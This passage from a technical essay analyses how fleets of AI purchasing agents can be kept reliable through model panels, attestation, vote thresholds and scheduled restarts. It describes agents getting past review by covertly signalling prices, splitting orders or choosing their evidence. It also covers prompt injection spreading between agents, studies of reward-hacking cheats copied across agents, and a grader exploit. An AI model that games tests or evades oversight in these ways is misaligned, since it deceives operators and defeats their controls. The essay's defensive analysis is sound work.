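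The main cause is that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The number of requests in the batch can change that order, and a tiny difference is enough to change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, controls only the randomness of sampling.

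Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the order of addition independent of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time for a set of requests from 26 to 42 seconds. An operator who controls the servers can therefore make a model deterministic. But ten identical models with identical inputs would also make identical mistakes, so their combined judgement would be no better than one model's.

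It is better to keep the models out of the replicated part. *State machine replication*, a set of course slides from the University of British Columbia, points out that the clients who submit commands may be nondeterministic, even though the copies that execute them must be deterministic. Purchasing agents can therefore act as clients and propose purchases, while ordinary code keeps the budget and places the orders. The code would still carry out a foolish purchase that met its rules, so someone has to judge the proposal first.

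### Semantic Quorum Assurance

Semantic Quorum Assurance, which He and Yu published in June 2026, has a panel of models judge a proposed change before code carries it out. They designed it for cloud systems, where an agent might have permission to delete files but not realise that they are the only backup. It works as follows:

1. The proposing agent writes a contract that states the exact change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It attaches its evidence, including what it read and why it wants the change.
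2. A control program scores the risk from 0 to 1. Riskier changes need a larger panel and more support.
3. A fixed rule selects the panel, favouring reliable models from different families, with different roles and few errors in common.
4. Each panel member examines the contract in a sealed environment from which it can't make changes. It then signs its vote together with the hashes of the contract and evidence and a number identifying the current state of the system.
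5. The control program adds up the approvals, weighting each by the member's reliability and a confidence score based on its past accuracy. The total must reach a threshold, and members in critical roles can veto the change.
6. The program combines the signatures into a certificate. A separate program, the execution gate, reruns the panel selection, checks the certificate and makes the change.

The certificate guarantees that the right panel approved this exact change, as long as nobody has compromised the gate or its keys. It doesn't guarantee that the panel judged correctly, which He and Yu could only estimate by testing.

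After setting some of their 500 scenarios aside for calibration and leaving out ambiguous ones, they tested the system on 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, five times each. They compared it with fixed rules, with an agent reviewing its own proposal, and with a panel that used one model throughout:

| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules in ordinary code | 34.7% | 2.1% |
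| The proposing agent | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The single-model panel did no better than one agent checking itself, because its members tended to make the same mistakes. Specialised roles also mattered. When He and Yu replaced roles such as security auditor and database administrator with generic ones, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes. Without vetoes, it approved 3.7%.

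The 0.3% figure is about two approvals in 600 trials, but the trials repeat only 120 unsafe scenarios. He and Yu generated these from templates and checked the labels themselves. The reported tests also measure mistakes rather than attacks, since none hid instructions in the contract or evidence. A purchasing fleet would also need its own trials, because the scenarios didn't cover financial transactions.

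### A purchase of 40,000 dollars

Suppose one of the ten agents wants to buy 40 printers at 1,000 dollars each. Under version 7, ordinary code would refuse the purchase without a panel, because the total of 40,000 dollars is above the daily limit of 10,000. Now suppose the operator has signed a version 8 that allows larger purchases if a panel approves them.

The contract would name the supplier, the printer model, the quantity, the price and the delivery address. Its conditions might be that the supplier is on the approved list and that the whole fleet spends no more than $100,000 that day. The evidence would include the request for the printers and several suppliers' quotes.

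With its adjustable weights set to 1, He and Yu's risk score is

R = 1 − (1 − max(B × P, I, D)) × (1 − U),

where B is how much the change affects, P the level of authority it needs, I how hard it is to reverse, D the sensitivity of the data and U the uncertainty in the evidence. If the purchase scores B = 0.4, P = 1, I = 0.8, D = 0.1 and U = 0.2, then R = 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. The high score comes mostly from the difficulty of getting the money back. In He and Yu's prototype, high-risk changes went to a panel of seven.

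Seven of the other nine agents could serve on the panel if they ran on sufficiently different models. If all ten ran on the same model, no panel would satisfy the selection rule, and the purchase would fail or go to a person. The operator could avoid this by keeping a separate set of reviewers, some to check for fraud and others to check the price or whether the company needs the printers.

If every vote has a weight of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, and the threshold is 4.5, five approvals are enough. Three compromised members contribute only 2.7, so they also need two honest members to misjudge the purchase. They can't raise their confidence scores, because the control program sets them. But a single compromised member with a veto could block the purchase.

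The panel adds seven model calls. In the prototype, high-risk changes took a median of 4.12 seconds and cost about eight cents each, which is negligible for a $40,000 purchase. The prototype allowed each member 20 seconds per call and two retries if its output was malformed, so the worst case would be 21 calls taking about a minute. Low-risk changes needed only two members, took 1.45 seconds and cost about half a cent.

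The state number in each vote also protects a shared budget. If two agents seek approval for purchases at the same time, the first purchase to go through changes the number and invalidates the other agent's certificate. The second agent must then get seven new votes based on the remaining budget. In He and Yu's design, unrelated resources have separate numbers, so a printer purchase needn't delay a change elsewhere.

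The gate remains a single point of failure, but its checks are deterministic, so state machine replication suits it much better than it suits the models. An operator who doesn't trust one machine to run the gate could run it on four with Castro and Liskov's protocol and tolerate one compromised machine.

### What remote attestation can show

An operator may also want proof that each agent is running the approved model. Remote attestation provides this with a key built into a processor or security chip:

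1. The operator sends the agent's machine a random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old reply.
2. The hardware records hashes of the software as it loads. With suitable software, these can include the model's weights and its system prompt.
3. The hardware signs the hashes and the random number.
4. The operator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

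Attestation gives good evidence about what a machine loaded but almost none about how the model will behave. It would reveal that someone had fine-tuned an agent's weights after approval or replaced version 7 with a forgery. It wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the weights that the operator approved, because their hash would be correct. A supplier's web page can also hijack a model without changing its weights or system prompt, and an agent that drifts has the same hashes as one that doesn't.

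The hardware can also fail. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack used a processor flaw to extract attestation keys from Intel's SGX, a widely used trusted execution environment. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted keys from newer Intel machines by tapping the connection to their memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports. TEE.fail requires physical access, so it matters most when the agents run on machines that the operator doesn't control. Each attestation report also covers only a particular moment, so the operator needs new reports to learn about later changes.

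Another way to check which model an agent is using is to rerun the same input and compare the outputs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work in which more than 98% of the tokens matched under fixed settings. That may be enough to recognise a model, though not to produce identical hashes. The method looks weaker for prose, where the paper accepts a match score as low as 0.10. Outputs from different providers' models averaged 0.114, so this check could accept the wrong model.

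### Actions that escape a vote

A panel can judge only what reaches it. Suppose a purchasing agent privately tells a supplier that the fleet will pay up to 1,000 dollars for a printer that normally costs 700. The supplier quotes 1,000, and the panel sees an ordinary purchase from an approved supplier. Sending every outgoing message through the gate would stop the agent from stating the figure openly, but it would require many more model calls, and the agent could still hide the figure in harmless-looking wording.

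An agent can also split one large action into small ones. If only purchases above 10,000 dollars need a panel, it could buy the 40 printers in four orders of 10,000 on four different days. Code that adds up orders by supplier and product over a month would catch this.

Other sequences have no total to check. In *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, He and Yu describe an agent that must make better use of computing resources. It moves work between machines in small, authorised steps until it has shut down the backup databases, a failure they call "intent loss". A purchasing agent might similarly drop one slow supplier at a time, each for a sensible reason, until the company depends on a single firm.

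*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to detect in real time because it emerges gradually from actions that look plausible on their own. Showing the panel the agent's recent history would help, but the panel would also need to know what counts as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no standard criterion that separates drift from acceptable adaptation. For example, an operator might want the agent to drop slow suppliers, but not so many that only one is left.

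The proposing agent also influences the panel by choosing the evidence. It could attach three expensive quotes and leave out a cheap one, and every document in the contract would still be genuine. A panel member could discover this by requesting its own quotes, but He and Yu's panel members have no network access, so the control program would have to collect the quotes.

Finally, an agent can do harm by proposing nothing. In some of Menon and colleagues' tests, models with a new goal invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares they had bought under the old one. A purchasing agent might likewise never cancel a standing order with a supplier that version 8 removed. The panel would have no proposal to review, so the operator would need ordinary code that compares all open orders with the current specification.

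## What if the agents counted as honest are wrong together?

Byzantine agreement protects the purchasing fleet as long as at most three of its ten agents are compromised, but the theory doesn't give the probability of staying within that limit. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the agents' risks are independent, the chance that more than three are compromised that year is about 0.1%. If the risk comes instead from one weakness that all ten share, the chance that an attacker compromises all of them is 5%, almost fifty times as high.

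A mixture of independent and shared risks is more realistic. Suppose each agent's risk is still 5%, but one percentage point of it comes from a shared weakness. The chance of losing more than three agents is then about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the shared weakness.

Adding agents protects only against failures with separate causes. In a fleet of 31 agents that can tolerate up to ten compromised ones, independent failures exceed that limit about once in six million years, but the shared weakness still makes the fleet fail 5% of the time.

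Shared weaknesses also matter when nobody attacks. If one agent misreads a rule, other agents running on the same model will probably misread it too. They all follow the protocol, so none of them counts towards the three compromised agents that the fleet can tolerate.

### The Honest Quorum Problem

Suppose the operator lets the fleet adopt small clarifications of its goal specification without a new signature from the operator, as long as seven of the ten agents approve. One agent proposes that subsidiaries of approved suppliers should count as approved. One such subsidiary is a company the operator dropped for fraud. No agent is compromised, but seven overlook this and sign. All the signatures are genuine and no agent voted twice, so every check in the protocol succeeds, and the fleet is now allowed to buy from the fraudulent company.

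He and Yu named this the Honest Quorum Problem in their July 2026 paper, and they prove that no rule for counting votes can prevent it. The rule must accept at least one set of votes, or the fleet could never approve anything. The agents could cast exactly those votes, on the same text and with the same evidence, both when all the subsidiaries are respectable and when one is fraudulent but the evidence doesn't mention it. Because the rule depends only on who signed what, it has to accept the clarification in both cases. Requiring ten signatures instead of seven doesn't help, because nothing in the protocol stops ten honest agents from making the same mistake.

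The fleet therefore needs something besides votes. He and Yu list four possibilities: a program that can test whether a proposal is valid, a verifier that everyone trusts, evidence that independently establishes validity, or a limit on how many honest agents will approve the same invalid proposal. If the question is who wrote a text, checking the operator's signature is a test of the first type. For the clarification, a program could compare the subsidiaries with a list of dropped suppliers without relying on the models' judgment.

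Only the fourth possibility relies on the judgement of the voting agents, and copies of one model are poorly suited to it because they can share the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of proposals contain wording that misleads every copy into approving something harmful. If the copies can form a quorum by themselves, the fleet approves at least those 5%, however many copies it has. Adding copies averages out only the mistakes that each one makes separately.

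### How many signatures to require

If the operator can limit the number of mistaken approvals, it can choose the number of required signatures to match. He and Yu add two quantities to n and f:

- e is the largest number of honest agents that will approve the same invalid proposal.
- u is the largest number of honest agents whose votes are unusable when a proposal is valid, because they wrongly reject it, abstain, time out or send a malformed answer.

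The number of required signatures, q, must then meet three conditions:

1. q > f + e. An invalid proposal can get signatures from all f compromised agents and from e mistaken ones, and this must not be enough.
2. q > (n + f)/2. This is the usual rule that stops two conflicting proposals from both passing.
3. q ≤ n − f − u. A valid proposal must be able to pass even if the compromised agents stay silent and u honest votes are unusable.

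The second condition doesn't contain e, because a mistaken agent still votes for only one of two conflicting proposals.

With ten agents, f = 2 and u = 1, the second condition requires more than six signatures and the third allows at most seven, so q must be 7. This is enough if e is 3 or 4, because an invalid proposal then gets at most five or six signatures, respectively. If e is 5, an invalid proposal can get seven signatures. The operator would then have to require eight, which a valid proposal might never get, so no q works.

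The ten agents cannot tolerate any unusable votes if the operator plans for three compromised agents instead of two. A valid change then needs at least seven signatures, but at most 7 − u are certain to arrive, so one honest agent that times out can block it. Together, the second and third conditions require n > 3f + 2u. Tolerating each unusable vote therefore requires two extra agents, and a fleet that must tolerate three compromised agents and one unusable vote needs twelve members.

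The first and third conditions together require n > 2f + e + u. For f = 2, e = 5 and u = 1, this means eleven agents and eight signatures. But if the eleventh agent is another copy of the model used by the five mistaken agents, it may well make the same mistake. That would raise e to 6, and the fleet would need a twelfth agent. Each further copy that makes the mistake also raises the required number of agents by one, so adding such copies never makes the fleet large enough.

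An operator could also use the broader definition of a Byzantine agent, which counts mistaken agents as well as compromised ones. With f = 2 and e = 3, the fleet would then have to tolerate five Byzantine agents, which takes 16 members instead of ten.

One of the three guarantees, that two conflicting proposals can never both pass, requires only that at most f agents are compromised. The other two also depend on e and u, which are statistical estimates. If each estimate has a 5% chance of being too low, both of these guarantees hold with a probability of at least 90%.

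### How often models make the same mistake

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes the majority of their outputs. This works well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, and each version went through a million tests. Most were very reliable, but at least two versions failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, far more often than independence would predict.

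Such results occur partly because some cases are hard for every agent. Suppose each purchasing agent approves the hardest tenth of harmful proposals half the time and always rejects the others, so it approves 5% overall. Even if the agents judge each proposal separately, about 1.7% of harmful proposals will be approved by at least seven of the ten. If every proposal were equally hard and each agent still approved 5%, fewer than one in ten million would get that many approvals.

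*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that an average can mislead, even for repeated answers from one model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a calculation that treated all questions as equally hard predicted a wrong consensus at most 0.6% of the time in three of four tests. The observed figures were between 42% and 60%.

Different models share mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

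Using models from different companies helped only a little. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, and more accurate models had more errors in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, although they compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers.

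Both studies used multiple-choice exams, and errors in the answer key may explain part of the overlap. If the key is wrong, two models that choose the right answer appear to share a mistake. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, avoided this problem with a test that has no right answers. They showed models 10,000 random strings of characters and had them choose A, B, C or D after each one. Different models' choices still had a correlation of up to 0.35, so shared knowledge and a faulty key can't explain all of the overlap. Agents asked to fill in a lost spending limit might show a similar shared preference.

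Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether voting improves answers to questions that are hard to check, such as forecasts. Five open models answered each question 25 times. None of the five voting rules was consistently more accurate than a single answer, although some helped on some question sets. The sets were small, with 35 to 100 questions each.

More elaborate voting doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set showed a statistically significant improvement over a plain majority vote.

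*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't show which one was right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters who all say 50% make the same size of error whatever the outcome. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider.

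Other evidence is more encouraging. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between independently trained models can be a good test of answers to reasoning problems if the models' errors differ enough. In He and Yu's trial of Semantic Quorum Assurance, the mixed panel also approved far fewer unsafe changes than the single-model one, though this was partly because of its roles and vetoes. Diversity can evidently help, but an operator has to measure how much it improves the fleet's own decisions.

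The exam results don't directly give a value for e. When agents vote yes or no, all mistaken approvals are the same wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often agents are wrong about the same proposals. Mistakes may also depend on who wrote the proposal. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A panel might likewise approve too many proposals from a purchasing agent that runs on a related model.

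### When the agents read the same evidence

Even very different models can make the same mistake if they rely on the same false information. Suppose ten agents look up a supplier in the same company register, and a fraudster has altered the entry. All ten may approve the supplier because of the false entry, even if each agent is careful.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, measure this exposure by the smallest number of faults that together reach enough agents to approve a proposal. If the fleet requires seven approvals and we consider only faulty sources, the numbers are:

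| Where the ten agents get their evidence | Faulty sources that can reach seven agents |
| --- | --- |
| One source for all ten | 1 |
| Three sources, for four, three and three agents | 2 |
| Five sources, for two agents each | 4 |
| Ten separate sources | 7 |

Adding agents without raising the number of approvals required can't improve these figures and may make them worse. If three agents join the three-source fleet and all use the first source, that source alone reaches seven agents. The figures also depend on knowing where each source gets its information, because two registers that copy from one database count as a single source.

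He and Yu designed a test with 120 tasks, 80 unsafe and 40 safe. In one unsafe task, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database that is still in use. A monitoring service falsely reports no activity, while the network logs and the database's own status report show that the copy is in use. The test compares panels of three reviewers, varying whether they share the same model and whether they share the same evidence.

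The paper specifies these tasks but gives no results from language models. Its percentages come from a separate simulation in which each reviewer is a random draw with a preset chance of accepting false evidence. When two of three approvals were enough, the simulated panels approved the following shares of unsafe changes:

| Panel | Unsafe changes approved |
| --- | --- |
| One model, shared false evidence | 97.3% |
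| Three models, shared false evidence | 96.8% |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% |
| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% |

These results follow from the assumptions. If each reviewer accepts a false report 94% of the time, at least two of three will accept it 99% of the time. Using three models made no difference because the comparison left out flaws in the models themselves. One real model might notice that a report looks implausible when another model doesn't. Running the 120 tasks would show how often this happens.

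Separate evidence also makes faults easier to notice. In the simulation, reviewers disagreed in 26% of cases when one model used shared evidence and in 91% when it used separate evidence. An operator could treat disagreement as a reason to check the sources.

In the Honest Quorum paper, however, votes count together only if they refer to identical evidence, which agents with separate sources don't have. The operator could put all the sources into one package and give every agent a copy. The agents could then see any conflicts between the sources, but an instruction hidden in any one source would reach every agent. For facts that a program can compare, such as a supplier's registration number, it seems safer for ordinary code to check the sources against each other before any model reads them.

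### Listing which agents may fail together

The limit f specifies only how many agents can fail. If f is 3, the protocol tolerates the failure of any three agents, whether they share a vendor or have nothing in common. An operator who knows what the agents share can instead list the groups that might fail together. Malkhi and Reiter developed this approach for quorums in *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (1998), and Hirt and Maurer did so for secure joint computation in *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation* (2000).

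The new condition, which replaces the ordinary limit of one third, is that no three groups on the list together cover the whole fleet. The overlap argument for ordinary quorums still applies. A quorum now consists of all the agents outside one group, so two quorums share all the agents outside two groups. If a third group contained all these shared agents, they could all be compromised and vote for conflicting specifications. If the list contains every possible group of f agents, the condition becomes n > 3f.

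Suppose twelve agents come from three vendors, four from each, and all the agents from any one vendor may fail together. The three vendors supply the whole fleet, so no protocol can guarantee agreement. With four vendors and three agents from each, any three vendors supply only nine agents, so the fleet can survive losing one vendor. In a synchronous network with signatures, where the usual limit on faulty agents is one half, the fleet can survive losing one vendor as long as no two vendors supply every agent, so three vendors are enough.

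With four vendors of equal size, counting agents gives the same answer, because n = 12 and f = 3 meet the usual bound. The list is more useful when vendors differ in size. If the four vendors supply five, three, two and two agents, the three largest cover only ten of the twelve, so the fleet can tolerate the compromise of any one vendor, even the one that supplies five. This is consistent with the one-third bound, which applies when any five agents might fail. A protocol that only counted agents would need 16 to tolerate five compromised ones.

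The operator should also plan for a hijacked agent from another vendor. Each group on the list then consists of one vendor's agents plus any one other agent. With four vendors of three agents each, every group has four members, and three groups can cover all twelve agents. Ten agents from five vendors, two from each, would be safer, because each group would have three members and three groups would cover at most nine of the ten.

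Agents can share more than a vendor. Suppose the twelve agents come from vendors A, B, C and D, but all the agents from C and D run in one cloud data centre. An attacker who controls the data centre controls six agents. Vendor A, vendor B and the data centre together cover the fleet, so the protection is gone, even though no three vendors cover it. Shared retrieval systems, software libraries and administrators can also create such groups.

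The operator may not know that some groups exist. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement linking the two. If two of the four vendors in the equal split secretly used the same model, the agents would really form groups of six, three and three, which together cover the fleet.

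The list protects agreement, but the fleet must also avoid approving bad proposals. Suppose one of four equal vendors is compromised and a second vendor's model makes an honest mistake. Then f and e are both 3, and if no votes are unusable, eight or nine signatures are enough. If the models of two honest vendors make the same mistake, e is 6 and an invalid proposal can get nine signatures, which is also the most a valid proposal is guaranteed. The error studies suggest that an operator should take this case seriously.

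### Estimating shared mistakes

The thresholds rely on the estimate of e, and a small test can't show that failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that there are fewer than one in 1,000 invalid proposals that more than e honest agents would approve, an operator needs to test about 3,000 invalid proposals and find no such case. A perfect score on the 80 unsafe tasks from He and Yu's test would show only that the rate is below about 3.7%. Both figures assume that the test cases are a random sample of the proposals the fleet will meet.

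The operator also has to test the agents as a group, because data on pairs isn't enough. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half of all proposals, and any two of them are wrong together on a quarter. In one fleet, either all three agents are wrong or exactly one is, with the four possible patterns equally likely, so all three are wrong together 25% of the time. In another, either none or exactly two are wrong, again with four equally likely patterns, so all three are never wrong together. Both fleets have the same individual and pairwise error rates, so an operator can't determine e from published correlations between pairs of models.

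Estimates also go out of date. A vendor may update a model without announcing it, and several vendors may start training on similar data. He and Yu suggest that an estimate should typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model, tool or source of evidence changes. They also recommend running test cases regularly to detect unannounced updates. Until new results are available, a person can decide.

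The most serious problem is that an attacker chooses which proposals the fleet sees. An average over routine clarifications is a poor guide to how the agents will judge wording designed to mislead them. Suppose a quorum would wrongly approve only one in 1,000 harmful proposals. An attacker with access to the same models can test proposals privately, and 1,000 random attempts would give a 63% chance of finding one that passes. A search that learns from each attempt would probably succeed sooner.

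He and Yu answer that e must then cover the worst proposal an attacker could choose, instead of an average one. The operator can't establish such a limit for free text by testing, because the attacker can always try wording that wasn't tested. The operator can restrict proposals, for example by letting agents choose only from a list of clarifications written by a person, and can test every one if the list is short enough. Keeping the agents' prompts secret also makes a private search harder, but a single compromised agent may be able to reveal them.

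## What happens when compromise spreads while the fleet is running?

Designers fix f, the limit on compromised agents, before a protocol starts. Even results that let an attacker corrupt new agents during a run, such as Katz's, require the total to stay within f. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker has to break into each agent separately. It fails if a compromised agent can compromise others by sending them messages, because the total can then keep growing as long as the fleet runs.

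Compromise can spread between language models because they read instructions and information as the same kind of text. Suppose a hidden instruction on a supplier's web page hijacks one purchasing agent and tells it to pass the instruction on. Some of the agents that read its messages obey, and they pass the instruction on in their own messages. Chu warns that a single compromised sub-agent can spread malicious intent through a whole network of agents that trust each other.

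Suppose a fleet of 31 agents is built to tolerate ten compromised ones. If an attacker hijacks one agent at noon and the number of compromised agents doubles every hour, it reaches ten after log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 hours, at about 3:20 p.m. The spread slows as fewer unaffected agents remain, but allowing for this only moves the time to about 3:50. With 301 agents and a limit of 100, simple doubling reaches the limit after 6.6 hours, so a fleet about ten times larger gives the operator only 3.3 more hours.

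An agreement protocol could speed up the spread of compromise if the models read its messages, since many protocols have every agent send messages to every other agent.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Bad behaviour can also spread without a planted instruction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on agents that could see each other's work. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The rules forbade writing code just to pass a test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

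When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of their members' code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. After seeing an accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the cheat already had an "accepted" label in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

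To test how far a single cheat could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, including one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents per network. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, roughly doubling every two rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another problem, no agent copied the planted cheat, so the rate of spread evidently depends a lot on the task.

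The spread also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may change with the setting. Mixing models could still slow the spread. If the instruction could compromise only 16 of the 31 agents in the fleet above, the number compromised would pass ten after about nine hours instead of four.

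An agent that copies a cheat hasn't necessarily broken the agreement protocol. Suppose a purchasing agent splits a 20,000-dollar order into two to get around the daily limit, the payment system accepts both halves, and nine other agents copy the method. All ten still follow the protocol, so none counts towards f. They would probably approve each other's split orders if they voted on them. In the Honest Quorum Problem's terms, the spread has raised e, the number of honest agents that make the same mistake.

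A similar case arose without a planted cheater at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), one agent found a flaw in the system that graded the proofs, and the exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through direct messages. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the exploit spread through the library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing, boycotting or filing complaints, but nobody was actively monitoring the complaints. Vaid notes that the agents had no tools to stop the exploit from spreading.

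### An attacker that moves from agent to agent

*How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) models compromise that moves between machines. The attacker has a fixed number of pebbles, each of which corrupts the machine it lies on, and may move them to other machines after every round. Over time the attacker can corrupt every machine in the network, but never more than a fixed fraction at once. When a pebble leaves a machine, the machine restarts with a clean copy of its software from read-only memory.

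Ostrovsky and Yung prove that if this fraction is small enough, the network can keep a shared database correct and secret, however the attacker moves. Their proof assumes that infection spreads no faster than machines recover. If it spreads faster, the whole network eventually becomes infected, which they call "a hopeless case".

Machines must also be able to erase old data. Suppose the ten purchasing agents share a threshold signing key, and any seven shares are enough to sign. An attacker that never controls more than three agents at once could still collect three shares on Monday, three on Tuesday and the seventh on Wednesday. The agents can prevent this by changing their shares every night:

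1. The key is the value P(0) of a secret polynomial P of degree 6, and agent i holds the share P(i). Seven shares determine the polynomial, while six reveal nothing about the key.
2. The agents jointly create a random polynomial R of the same degree, with R(0) = 0.
3. Agent i replaces its share with P(i) + R(i) and deletes the old one.

The key stays the same because R(0) is zero, but Monday's shares lie on a different polynomial from Tuesday's, so the attacker can't combine them. This protection fails if honest agents keep their old shares, because the attacker can collect those later. The agents also have to keep refreshing their shares even when idle, since a long enough pause gives the attacker time to collect a full set. Ostrovsky and Yung's full scheme also splits each share among the other machines.

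### Restarting agents on a schedule

Castro and Liskov added regular restarts to their protocol in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000) and gave a fuller account in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002). Each machine restarts even if nobody suspects it is faulty. The system can then survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the machines become faulty within a short "window of vulnerability". This window can be as short as a few minutes under normal conditions. Without restarts, the one-third limit applies to all the faults that ever occur.

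The faster compromise spreads, the more often agents must restart. If the number of compromised agents doubles every hour, each one compromises about 0.69 others per hour (the natural logarithm of 2). That number falls if agents stay compromised for less than 1/0.69 ≈ 1.44 hours on average. If restarts are spread evenly over time, a newly compromised agent waits on average half an interval for its next restart, so every agent must restart at least once every 2.9 hours or so.

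A restarting agent can't vote, so the fleet needs extra agents. If k of the n agents may be restarting while f others are compromised, a quorum can require at most n − f − k agents. Any two quorums must share more than f agents, so n must be at least 3f + 2k + 1.

For the fleet of 31, suppose that each restart takes ten minutes:

| Agents restarting at once | Compromised agents tolerated | Time to restart all 31 | Outbreak that doubles hourly |
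| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | Never | Grows |
| 1 | 9 | 5.2 hours | Grows |
| 3 | 8 | 1.8 hours | Shrinks |

Restarting three agents at a time looks best here, even though it lowers the limit from ten compromised agents to eight. An outbreak that began with one agent would then reach fewer than three in total on average, although it could still exceed the limit by chance.

Scheduled restarts can also miss an agent that misbehaves right after its restart. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues therefore let correct machines trigger the recovery of others that they detect or suspect to be compromised (*Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*). To stop compromised agents from abusing this, the fleet could require requests from f + 1 agents, so that at least one comes from an honest agent. The software that carries out restarts must be beyond the agents' control,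 or a compromised agent could cancel its own restart.

### What a restart can cure

A restart removes whatever the machine doesn't reload. For a language-model agent, that may be the conversation, the stored memory or the weights, and each kind of compromise requires a different one:

| Compromise | What may cure it | What can bring it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hijacking through something the agent read | Clearing the conversation | Reading the same text again |
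| False or malicious entries in stored memory | Erasing the memory or restoring an older copy | A copy made after the attack |
| Tampered weights | Reloading weights that match the approved hash | The attacker's continued access to the machine |
| Misalignment in the approved weights | Nothing short of a different or retrained model | Every restart |

Vaid's results support clearing the conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The notes may have carried over a little of the effect, or the difference may be chance. Many agents cheated without having seen a cheat, and a restart can't be expected to change that.

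Erasing stored memory disrupts the fleet more, because agents often need their memory to be useful. Restoring an older copy may also bring back the malicious entry, which Chu notes can lie unused for weeks before it affects the agent. Ostrovsky and Yung solved a related problem, in which machines had to erase data and still recover their history. Their machines erase data locally while the network as a whole keeps it. A purchasing agent could likewise delete its own notes at every restart and fetch the current specification and budget from the rest of the fleet. If it accepts the newest text signed by the operator, it needs only one honest, up-to-date agent to supply that text.

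Restarts don't remove the weakness that let the attacker in. In *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, Platania, Obenshain and colleagues combine restarts with compiler-based diversity, which produces different versions of the same program so that one exploit is less likely to work on all of them. An operator could do something similar by switching an agent to a different model when it restarts. That would help against an instruction that works on only one model, but if the new model is misaligned, the switch makes things worse.

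### Messages with fixed fields

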